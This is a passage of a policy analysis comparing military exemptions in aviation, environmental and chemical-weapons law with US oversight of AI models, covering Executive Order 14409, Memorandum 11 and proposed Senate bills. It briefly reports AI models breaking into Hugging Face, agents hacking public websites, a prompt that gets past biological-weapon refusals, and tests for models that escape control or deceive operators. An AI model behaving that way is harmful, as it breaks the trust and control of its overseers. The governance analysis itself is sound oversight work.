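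A transmission would also have been more useful if the jet had carried a receiver. In the NTSB's simulation, an ADS-B In system would have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. Their existing equipment alerted them about 19 seconds before impact, with no spoken directions on where to look.

#### Two bills and an unfinished deal

Congress first acted in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. According to FLYING, the act generally required military training flights within 30 miles of Washington to broadcast their position, but the defence and transport secretaries could waive this for national security or if they judged that airliners weren't at risk. KSL's *Senate unanimously approves military helicopter safety legislation* notes that the requirement didn't specify what kind of alert the helicopters had to send. The NTSB strongly opposed the provision, and the law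 firm DLA Piper (2026) says it widened the exemptions.

The ROTOR Act would have repealed that provision, narrowed the exception for military helicopters and required ADS-B In. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025. The Pentagon then withdrew its support, citing "significant unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks", according to FLYING's *At Eleventh Hour, Defense Department Raises Concerns About ROTOR Act*. In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, one vote short of the two-thirds required under a fast-track procedure.

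According to the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor, the House's own bill, the ALERT Act, makes transmitting the default for military helicopters but allows exceptions. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 7613* explains that the bill defines "special mission" to limit when military aircraft can fly without transmitting. That would help with the problem of the evaluation flight, provided the definition is narrow. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reported that the House voted 396 to 10 for the version that also requires receivers on aircraft near busy airports, including military aircraft.

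On 17 November 2026, almost 22 months after an Army helicopter hit an airliner, negotiators from both chambers announced a compromise on civilian aircraft that settled what airliners must carry. They still had to agree on rules for the military, as Funk (2026) reported in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* and Walsh (2026) reported a day later in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. The military was not solely responsible for the delay. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026) recounts that the NTSB has recommended ADS-B In since 2008 without persuading the FAA to require it.

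### Environmental exemptions, by category and by case

Some exemptions in environmental law are categorical, applying automatically to everything of a certain kind, while others must be granted case by case. The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment has moved from the first kind to the second. The original 1985 version did not cover projects "serving national defence purposes". In 1999 the Court of Justice considered an airport at Bolzano in Italy that had both military and civilian users, and held that the exemption didn't apply because the airport's main use was commercial. Since a 2003 amendment, a government has had to decide case by case that an assessment would harm defence, and since 2014 the project must also have defence as its only purpose.

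The EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, used the case-by-case approach from the start. Article 2(3) lets member states allow exemptions "in specific cases for certain substances" where defence makes them necessary. If an air force needs a primer containing chromates, which protect metal from corrosion but can cause cancer, its government can exempt that primer without exempting the paint used in barracks. Someone has to work out why a substitute won't do. The clause is weak because each government decides for itself whether an exemption is necessary. Manufacturers that supply several armies may also need several exemptions. In 2025, the Commission proposed broadening the clause as part of its defence package.

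#### Groom Lake

American law on hazardous waste lets the president exempt a federal facility if this is in the "paramount interest of the United States". An exemption lasts at most a year, but the president can renew it. The president must report each exemption to Congress and give the reasons for it.

*Kasza v. Browner* (1998) concerned a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, often called Area 51. Former workers and the widows of two others alleged that the Air Force had made people ill by burning hazardous waste in open pits. They sued the Air Force over the burning and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to inspect the site. The EPA inspected it while the cases were under way, and a judge ruled that the agency had to publish the results unless the president granted an exemption. President Clinton granted one in 1995.

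The exemption covered only the disclosure of classified information and left the rules on burning waste in place. But the workers still lost, because the government also invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The appeals court agreed that the case against the Air Force couldn't continue without that evidence. The Air Force still had a legal duty to follow the waste rules, but the people those rules were meant to protect had no way to enforce them. Later presidents of both parties renewed the exemption each year.

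#### Fines for federal facilities

In most other places, the difficulty was that nobody could punish the government. Ohio sought fines over pollution at Fernald, a uranium plant that served the weapons programme, but the Supreme Court ruled in April 1992 that Congress hadn't clearly waived the federal government's immunity from penalties for past violations. Within six months, Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states fine federal facilities, including military bases, for breaking hazardous waste law and required the EPA to inspect these facilities every year. The Act kept the president's power to exempt a site.

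This seems the most sensible American arrangement. Every base has the same duties as a private company, an outsider inspects it, and a base that can't comply needs an exemption signed by the president. The act also set special rules for old munitions and for waste aboard naval ships, which let legislators adjust for military needs without exempting the whole department.

#### Naval sonar

*Winter v. NRDC* (2008) concerned 14 Navy training exercises off southern California. Crews used powerful sonar to practise finding quiet submarines, and the sound can injure or disturb whales and dolphins. In its assessment, the Navy predicted about 170,000 behavioural disturbances, but it argued that it had trained there for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal.

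A deputy defence secretary exempted the Navy's sonar exercises for two years from the law protecting marine mammals, on condition that the Navy took precautions. President Bush also exempted them from a coastal law. No comparable exemption covered the law that requires environmental impact statements, so the environmental group NRDC relied on that law. A trial judge let the exercises continue with restrictions, two of which the Navy contested. One required it to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

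The Supreme Court lifted both restrictions. It held that an injunction requires serious harm to be likely, not just possible. It also gave great weight to senior officers' evidence that the restrictions would spoil the training, while noting that military interests don't always prevail. The Court didn't decide whether the Navy should have prepared a full impact statement, which the Navy was already writing. Four other restrictions stayed in place because the Navy hadn't challenged them. The judges were much more reluctant to interfere with the Navy's training than to let the law require the Navy to study its effects.

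### Contact with civilians, signatures, time limits and investigators

| Exemption | Who is exposed | Who grants it | When it ends | Who examines failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State aircraft, Chicago Convention | Other air traffic | Nobody; it is automatic | When the state use ends | National bodies |
| US exception for position signals | Airline passengers and crew | FAA, by agency | When the mission stops being sensitive | NTSB, if a civil aircraft is involved |
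| REACH defence clause | Workers and the environment | Each member state, by case | National decision | National authorities |
| Groom Lake | Site workers | President, by site | After a year, unless renewed | EPA inspects; classified findings stay secret |
| Navy sonar, marine mammal law | Marine mammals | Defence secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary | Within two years | Courts, to a limited extent |

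Who approves an exemption appears to matter more than whether it expires. Presidents renewed the Groom Lake exemption so regularly that its deadline led to little reconsideration, but the exemption still covered only one site and only disclosure. The exception for position signals began with stricter conditions but came to cover an evaluation flight, because the FAA approved agencies in bulk and the defence department judged which flight paths were sensitive. The comparison is rough, since there are far more helicopter flights than secret air bases and no president could approve each flight.

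When a military accident involves civilians, outsiders take part in the investigation. The NTSB investigated the collision because an Army aircraft had hit an airliner. The loss of the Nimrod involved no civilian aircraft, so an independent account of the wider failures depended on ministers agreeing to commission one. Independent investigation can also protect the military from misplaced blame. After the collision, investigators who worked for neither the Army nor the FAA found that the FAA's route was a larger problem than the switched-off signal, which would have been easy to blame.

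### How far the comparison carries to AI

The Nimrod is the closest parallel to the defence-tuned copy of Model A. Both began as civilian products and were later modified in ways that changed their risks. A ministry that trusts its version because the public model has operated safely for a year would be repeating the assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years. The A400M suggests a better division of work, in which civilians test the weights for general dangers and military testers judge what the armed forces have added. This only works if each side can tell which risks it is responsible for, and those risks are harder to divide for a general-purpose model than for an aircraft.

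The duty of due regard also applies fairly well to AI models, since theft and escapes from a network are the dangers that a ministry's mandate covers least. However, controllers can keep aircraft a thousand feet apart or close a stretch of river, but no similar measure keeps a stolen copy of Model B away from a hospital.

The secrecy objection is weaker for AI than for helicopters. Anyone with a cheap receiver can locate an aircraft from its position signal, and the FAA had no encrypted version to offer, whereas an AI test report can be restricted to a few people with security clearance. Groom Lake is a better comparison, since EPA inspectors entered one of the most secret places in the country and the president restricted only what the public could learn. The case is also a warning, because the confidential inspection did not help the workers in court.

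Aviation's greatest advantage is that its failures are hard to hide. A collision leaves wreckage and radar tracks, and the victims' families press Congress for years. Outsiders learned of the break-in at Hugging Face partly because the victim was another company. If Model B gave bad advice on a classified network, or if spies copied its weights, there might be no visible event and no investigator entitled to ask about one. Even near misses would be difficult to count. The NTSB's analysis found no standard measure of when two aircraft are too close, and near misses involving an AI model have no comparable distance to measure.

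Waivers tied only to a date also suit AI poorly. The Nimrod's dangerous changes came about a decade apart, so an annual review could have caught each one. Defence models can change much faster, so a waiver could still be in force after the assessed version has been replaced.

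## Testing by security agencies in the United States

In June 2026 President Trump gave security agencies most of the work of assessing AI for both civilian and military use, whereas civilian and military authorities had divided the assessment of the A400M. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, lets the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the War Department, decide which commercial models are so good at hacking that the government should see them early. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of 5 June, leaves the armed forces and intelligence agencies to do their own testing of the AI they use.

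### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order is published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave three bodies 60 days to set up a review process: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. The Commerce Department, home of the civilian testing centre, has only a consulting role. The process has four steps:

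1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting White House advisers, CISA and others in the War Department.
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
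4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The partners get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have tools as capable. The order also directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. A Treasury-led clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

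The period is at most 30 days and ends when the partners get the model, rather than at its public release. The order doesn't specify how long the partners should have the model before the public does. Developers can also ask for a decision on a model still in development, so a review could start before anyone has chosen a use for it.

The second step is ambiguous. The order directs the agencies to determine a threshold for designating models, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. That phrase could mean the threshold itself, but the think tank IAPS takes it to mean the decision on each model. On either reading, the NSA helps build the test and makes the final decision on at least part of the result.

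### What the order leaves out

The new test keeps only one of the three dangers named in President Biden's 2023 order, cyberattacks. It would not cover a model that could help an amateur obtain a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety toward AI security, meaning the protection of AI and networks from outside threats.

Review is also voluntary. The order expressly rules out using it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, so agencies gain no power to block a release, demand repairs or obtain a model from an unwilling developer. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have ordered licensing without authority from an existing statute or a new one. The Congressional Research Service notes that further gaps could open if officials draw the criteria too narrowly or the review is too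 short to find the risks. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027.

The White House has since left open-weight models, which anyone can download, out of the testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Judging by the title, the reason may be that a review could slow that adoption. This is backwards from the point of view of capability, because a company can cut off access to a model on its own servers but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

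### Memorandum 11 and the agencies' own AI

The White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) is mainly about adopting AI faster. It covers the War Department, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that develops or uses national security systems. These agencies are to get the most advanced models "without delay" and from several suppliers.

The memorandum also requires security agencies to carry out "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of the AI they adopt, but it does not set passing scores or name an outside tester. The AI must be reliable, robust (it keeps working outside its intended conditions), steerable (people can shape its behaviour toward given objectives) and controllable (people can monitor and correct it). The NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence are to write standard methods.

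Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use and civil liberties, an arrangement Horowitz welcomed. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, censorship and ideological bias. It leaves autonomous weapons to an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

#### The ban on vendors disabling systems

Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company has the ability to block, disable or degrade an AI system their people depend on, or to materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This goes further than a promise not to interfere, because the company must be unable to do so. After the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon would understandably want this, as would a commander in the middle of an operation.

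However, the rule makes it harder for developers to fix safety problems in classified copies. Suppose Model A's developer discovers a prompt that gets past the model's refusals on biological weapons. The developer can repair the public version that afternoon, but must wait for official approval to make a material change to the classified copy. If the fault is serious enough to justify withdrawing the model, only the government can withdraw the classified copy. The rule therefore makes the government's own monitoring much more important.

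It is unclear how the rule fits OpenAI's February agreement, under which the company says it keeps full control of the filters around its models. A filter that refuses an analyst's request could count as blocking use under the rule. The government could approve the filter, but then the company would arguably not have full control of it.

Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year, which they must report in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

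#### What happened to the 2024 memorandum

Memorandum 11 rescinds and replaces Biden's 2024 memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, along with the associated guidance. The 2024 memorandum made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, a civilian body and the forerunner of today's US centre, the main government contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. It already assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA. An accompanying framework listed uses of AI that national security agencies had to avoid.

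The replacement directs officials to write a new governance policy for AI in national security systems. The policy should be as consistent as possible with M-25-21, the memorandum that requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI but exempts national security systems. This could narrow the exemption considerably, although the instruction applies only "to the extent appropriate".

#### Which deliverables have appeared

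| Due under Memorandum 11 | Deadline | Public status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Update to Directive 3000.09 | 3 September | No published update evident |
| Governance policy for national security systems | 3 September | Unclear |
| Classified annex | 3 September | Secret by design |
| Computing roadmap, including an AI test range | 3 September | Unclear |
| Faster procurement processes | 3 October | Unclear |
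| Joint strategy for AI risk management | 3 October | Unclear; White House officials review it before publication |
| Standard testing methods | 3 October | Unclear; publication only "where appropriate" |

Outsiders cannot tell whether a document is late or secret. The directive matters most here because it governs the weapons that Anthropic refused to support. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the dangers of a rapid update. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for human judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive's definitions over a complete rewrite.

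### Models A and B under both documents

In the EU, a civilian office supervises general-purpose models, and military systems are exempt. The United States does nearly the reverse. A defence agency assesses commercial models by what they can do, whoever the customer is, and the agencies that use AI for defence are accountable for it internally. The order contains no defence exemption, but it also imposes no duties on developers from which they could be exempted.

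Suppose the ministry in the running example is the War Department and every version scores above the NSA's threshold.

| Version | Executive Order 14409 | Memorandum 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Public Model A | NSA can designate it; the developer may offer early access | Does not apply |
| Classified copy | Same weights, so the NSA's result still holds | Agency tests the system; vendor must be unable to disable it |
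| Fine-tuned copy | No rule on when a changed model needs a new assessment | Same |
| Model B | NSA can designate it, but the access period has no release to count back from | Same |

The public model gets the most outside scrutiny, at least if its developer cooperates. The fine-tuned copy could be much better at hacking if the War Department trained it on records of real operations. The NSA, which is part of the same department, might well test the model again after fine-tuning, but the order doesn't require this.

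Model B has no "other trusted partners", so the third and fourth steps of the order don't really fit it, and its assessment depends almost entirely on Memorandum 11. The memorandum requires tests of whether the model works and measures to protect confidentiality, which ought to cover theft of the weights. But nobody has to check whether Model B can explain how to make a pathogen, and test results don't have to be shared outside the national security agencies. If the department trains the model itself, which the memorandum allows when commercial products are unsuitable, the developer, tester and user could all be in one department.

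### The case for the NSA

The NSA has clearances and military knowledge that civilian testers mostly have to get from others. It can test a model with secret exploits on a copy of a defended network, then give the results to the people who protect the real one. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency had used AI in various forms for decades, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Early access to AI models has support in both parties. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" for intelligence agencies to go without it.

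Speed is another advantage. The agencies finished the framework in 60 days, while the European Commission could not enforce its rules for AI models until two years after the AI Act became law. The American framework was faster partly because it is voluntary, which leaves much less to dispute.

These are good reasons for the NSA to test models' hacking abilities, but weaker reasons for it to be the government's main judge of dangerous models, since knowing how to break into networks doesn't help much with pathogens. Himes himself thought the Commerce Department should have a role. *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that spy agencies and Commerce disagreed before the order about who should run the tests.

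The NSA also has an interest in whether a model can find unknown software flaws, because such flaws are useful for spying, as the one behind EternalBlue was. Early access to a model lets the agency warn software makers about flaws or exploit them before the makers fix them. The order calls for limits on what the government may do with the models but leaves the details to the framework. The Congressional Research Service adds that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

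### Secret criteria and a single judge

In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objects that the programme is less voluntary than it looks. He says that if a developer declines to hand over a model, the NSA can still label it using a benchmark that the developer can neither see nor contest. The order requires officials to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The label imposes no legal duties by itself, but a company might reasonably fear how customers or other agencies would use it.

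Keeping the test tasks secret is easy to defend, because if they leaked, developers could train on them and foreign hackers would learn what the NSA considers hard. There is less reason to hide the threshold for review. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep the detailed tests classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. It compares this with export controls on chips, which use public measures such as processor speed. A capability screen seems better, because a screen based on computing power would miss some strong models, as California's has.

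*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, criticizes the NSA's role in both helping to set the standard and deciding who meets it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. If the agency designates a model that isn't very dangerous, the developer loses time and the government wastes effort. If it misses a very dangerous model, that model is released without the precautions it needed. Developers also have less reason to volunteer when they can't check that the NSA treats their competitors the same way.

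Congress can't easily make up for this. Neither the order nor the memorandum requires a report to Congress on the designations, the test results or the waivers. Committees can hold hearings and demand information from the agencies, but for now they have to know what to ask for. Bills in the Senate would set up more formal oversight.

### A proposal for outside assessors

Liu would let the NSA keep the final say but have federally funded research and development centres do the testing. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for one government sponsor. Liu's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and AI companies don't fund them.

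The full proposal appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The agencies would write the benchmark as they do now. When a developer volunteered a model, the Pentagon would assign it to a centre, which would test it in an isolated environment and keep complete logs. The centre would then send a classified report stating, for each standard, that the model exceeds the threshold, that it doesn't, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would have that report when making a decision.

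Liu borrows the design from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Under FedRAMP, accredited outsiders assess a service and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. Liu estimates the cost at roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million in each later year.

The "undetermined" verdict is a good idea because a test that fails to draw out an ability doesn't show that the ability is absent. A written record would also make it awkward for a director to ignore the evidence. But the proposed assessors are independent of the developers but not of the Pentagon, which sponsors them and would pay for the tests. An assessor that can lose its work, as the Institute for Defense Analyses did at the Pentagon's test office, may be reluctant to contradict its sponsor. The first year would also cost two to five times the civilian US centre's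 entire budget for fiscal 2026, so Congress could get considerably more independence by spending the money there.

Liu also recommends that NIST, the civilian standards agency, take public comments and then publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. The order gives no criteria, although early access to the best models is commercially valuable. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership set up in 2021, shows what can happen without such criteria. It never published clear membership rules, its first members were mostly the largest cloud and security companies, and CISA's own advisory committee eventually told it to be more transparent.

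### Voluntary review in practice

The government began intervening in model releases before the framework existed. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. It later lifted the controls by letter but reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the letter gave no criteria for reimposing them.

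On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Twelve days later, the administration cleared a broad launch.

Adam Conner recounts these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that the steps together do, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model. He objects to using such a power without public rules or judicial review. He gives the hypothetical example of an administration that names one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the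 other.

Conner is persuasive about the pressure on companies, because a request is hard to refuse when the same government has just pulled a competitor's product. But both of his main examples came before the framework was ready, and the export controls came from a different department. The examples show that the government can block a release by other means, and are much weaker evidence of how the NSA's reviews work.

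Reviews before release also come too late for some dangers. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a version of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI disclosed this less than two weeks after GPT-5.6 received clearance. The order lets a developer involve the government during development, but it doesn't require anyone to contain a model in the developer's own laboratory.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported its completion two days later. Semafor expected it to mirror evaluations already under way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House meeting on 4 August. That day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details, which leaves other developers, researchers and allied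 governments without them.

In September a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A small company can't prepare for a review, or sensibly decide whether to volunteer for one, if only its larger rivals have read the rules.

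The White House and several leading companies have also released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which points toward an industry standard for self-regulation. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the commitment a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

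There is still little public evidence about the reviews. Kosiba didn't say in August which companies were taking part. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity in September, is the kind of model the order was written for, but the secrecy makes it hard to know what the NSA's benchmark would add to OpenAI's own finding. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covers or who can read it. He also asked whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's AI Security Institute could lose access to the models it most needs to test.

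## Designs that combine duties on models with defence oversight

Executive Order 14409 sorts AI models by capability and the EU's exemption sorts AI systems by purpose. One set of rules can do both, as the Chemical Weapons Convention has since 1997. Under its purpose-based ban, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine, industry or protection against chemical attack, and the type and quantity held fit that use. The treaty also requires governments to declare chemicals by substance and quantity, using three lists called schedules.

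Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks, dyes and mustard gas. Even if nobody suspects a factory's owner of wanting to make mustard gas, the government must declare the factory if it produces more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year, and inspectors can routinely visit if it produces more than ten.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to declare also applies to armies. A defence laboratory may make small amounts of the nerve agent sarin to test gas masks, because protection is a permitted purpose, but its government must declare the laboratory and let inspectors in. A military purpose can make the work legal, but it doesn't exempt the work from the treaty. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, doesn't apply at all to systems with an exclusively military purpose.

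Using both triggers also helps when the lists are out of date. The nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England in 2018 was not on any of the schedules, so no government had to declare it. But using it was still illegal because the ban depends on purpose. Members added that family of agents to the schedules the following year. Compute thresholds for AI will probably need updating much more often.

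The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for inspecting secret sites, called managed access. A government can cover equipment, remove papers or log off computers before inspectors enter, but it must make every reasonable effort to show in other ways that it is complying. The Convention is weakest when governments don't declare everything they have. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, yet the treaty's investigators later blamed its air force for sarin attacks in 2017.

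The chemical weapons treaty shows that armed forces can accept a duty to declare dangerous materials they are allowed to have. The comparison with AI is far from perfect, however. Governments agreed to give up chemical weapons, while their armed forces want capable models. Quantity also matters little for AI, because one stolen copy of the weights is enough to run the model.

### Five designs

Legislators could combine duties on models with defence oversight in at least five ways. Existing laws and bills contain parts of each.

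| Design | Trigger | Assessor | Who sees the results | After a failed test | What defence is spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer duties, with military use exempt | Model crosses a capability threshold | Developer, checked by a civilian regulator | Regulator; the public gets a summary | Developer fixes or restricts the model | Outside control of how forces use it |
| Security-cleared unit in a civilian institute | Ministry adopts or substantially changes a model above the threshold | Cleared civilian testers | Ministry, unit and a legislative committee | Ministry fixes the fault or seeks a waiver | Publication; review of missions and targets |
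| Independent advisory board | Board chooses what to examine | Board's staff | Ministry and legislature; the public where possible | Minister must answer in writing | Binding orders |
| Time-limited waivers | Ministry can't meet a duty in time | Ministry, questioned by legislators | Legislative committees | Waiver ends and the duty returns | The duty, for a while |
| Contract conditions | Ministry buys a model | Ministry's own testers | Buyer and supplier | Buyer withholds payment or ends the contract | Outside review |

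### Developer duties and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The EU's AI Act already follows the developer-duties design if its defence exemption covers only systems. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go further. It covers AI trained with more than 10^26 operations and would apply to anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The duties could begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run.

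The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme. Testers would look for signs that a model might escape control, deceive its operators or help a foreign adversary build weapons, among other things. The department's red teams would need to be comparable in skill to sophisticated attackers, and outsiders would carry out classified assessments where feasible. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request.

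The bill has no defence exemption. It defines deployment as giving anyone outside the developer access, so selling Model B to the War Department would count as deployment. A company that deployed a model without taking part in the programme would pay at least $1 million a day.

The bill would require developers to take part in the programme and supply information before deploying a model, but it would not let the department block a release because of alarming results. The department would report the risks to the developer and recommend ways to contain them. Within 360 days, it would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

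The threshold is another weakness, since Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations to train. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect. The choice of assessor is easier to defend, because the department's laboratories have staff with security clearances and a deep knowledge of weapons. But the department also builds nuclear warheads, so it would hardly be independent if Model B were meant for that work.

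The bill has made little progress. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced. Senator Marsha Blackburn co-sponsored it, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), and a broader draft Senate AI bill posted on her website includes an evaluation programme with the same name. In September 2026 the two sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing AI agents that had hacked into public websites. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled there would be no action on AI before a recess lasting past the November elections. President Trump dismissed talk of AI taking over the world as a hoax. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before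 the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Cleared testers and advisory boards

A security-cleared unit within a civilian institute could test models the institute can't normally see, without needing access to war plans. If the ministry fine-tuned Model A, for example, a few cleared testers would go to the ministry's site and repeat the tests their colleagues had run on the public version, including those on cyberattacks and biological weapons. They could then tell the rest of the institute which hash they had tested, when, and whether the copy was more dangerous than the original.

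The main difficulty is that the government decides who gets a clearance. In the United States, *Egan* makes that decision very hard to challenge, so a department that disliked the unit could leave its applications unprocessed. Legislators could set a deadline for clearance decisions, or let the unit recruit people who already have clearances. The second option is quicker, but many recruits would come from the agencies they would assess, and might hope to return.

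An advisory board would be cheaper and less threatening to commanders. The nuclear Safety Board's record suggests that a board also needs someone who can settle disputes over access within days, and members who stay in office until their successors arrive. Otherwise, a ministry can stop the board from working by delaying access or waiting for members' terms to end.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI. The committee isn't a substitute for an independent board. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and that most members are other senior Pentagon officials. It has no dedicated staff or budget and need only meet once every three months.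 The Pentagon was due to set it up by 1 April 2026, but at the end of June no public document showed whether it had. The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

### Waivers that legislators hear about

American law already requires reports on one kind of military AI waiver. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use, but the deputy defense secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. Since the 2026 act, the Pentagon has had to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though it can have a classified annex. Memorandum 11's waivers, by contrast, go to two White House advisers.

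Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a broader version in June 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) lists "high-consequence" uses, including support for lethal targeting, cyber operations outside the Pentagon's own networks, and autonomous weapons. A very senior official would have to confirm in writing that testers had tried the system under realistic conditions, that lawyers had reviewed it, and that operators could switch it off. Congress would get 15 days' notice before the first use in each category. In extraordinary circumstances, notice could instead be given within 48 hours after use began, with an explanation.

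Under this bill, a military purpose adds duties instead of removing them. The emergency rule delays only the notice, so testing must still come first. This is stricter than waiving the tests and could be too strict in a sudden war. A test waiver should probably end on a fixed date or when the model changes substantially, whichever comes first, so that an army can't keep using permission it got for an older version.

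Gillibrand's bill went to the Armed Services Committee on 2 June, according to the U.S. Senate's *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Some of her proposals got further as part of the committee's defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. The Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026) lists a ban on using AI for nuclear launch, notification of attempts to steal or compromise the Pentagon's AI models, and a strategy for testing those models for biological risks. A strategy would not guarantee testing, but it would at least address a danger that Memorandum 11 doesn't mention.

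### Procurement as enforcement

A ministry can also put safety duties in its contracts without needing a new regulator. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argue that procurement is one way states carry out their legal obligations and policy commitments. They propose that militaries write explicit, testable requirements before inviting bids, and publish their expectations on matters such as error rates, documentation and testing. The contract would then set out what the supplier must prove and who is accountable if the product fails.

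The supplier of the defence-tuned copy of Model A might, for example, have to show with 95% confidence that the model helps with fewer than 1% of requests about biological weapons. That would take about 300 independent test requests without a failure, repeated after each major update. Suppliers would know the standard before they started work, and the ministry could refuse to pay if they missed it.

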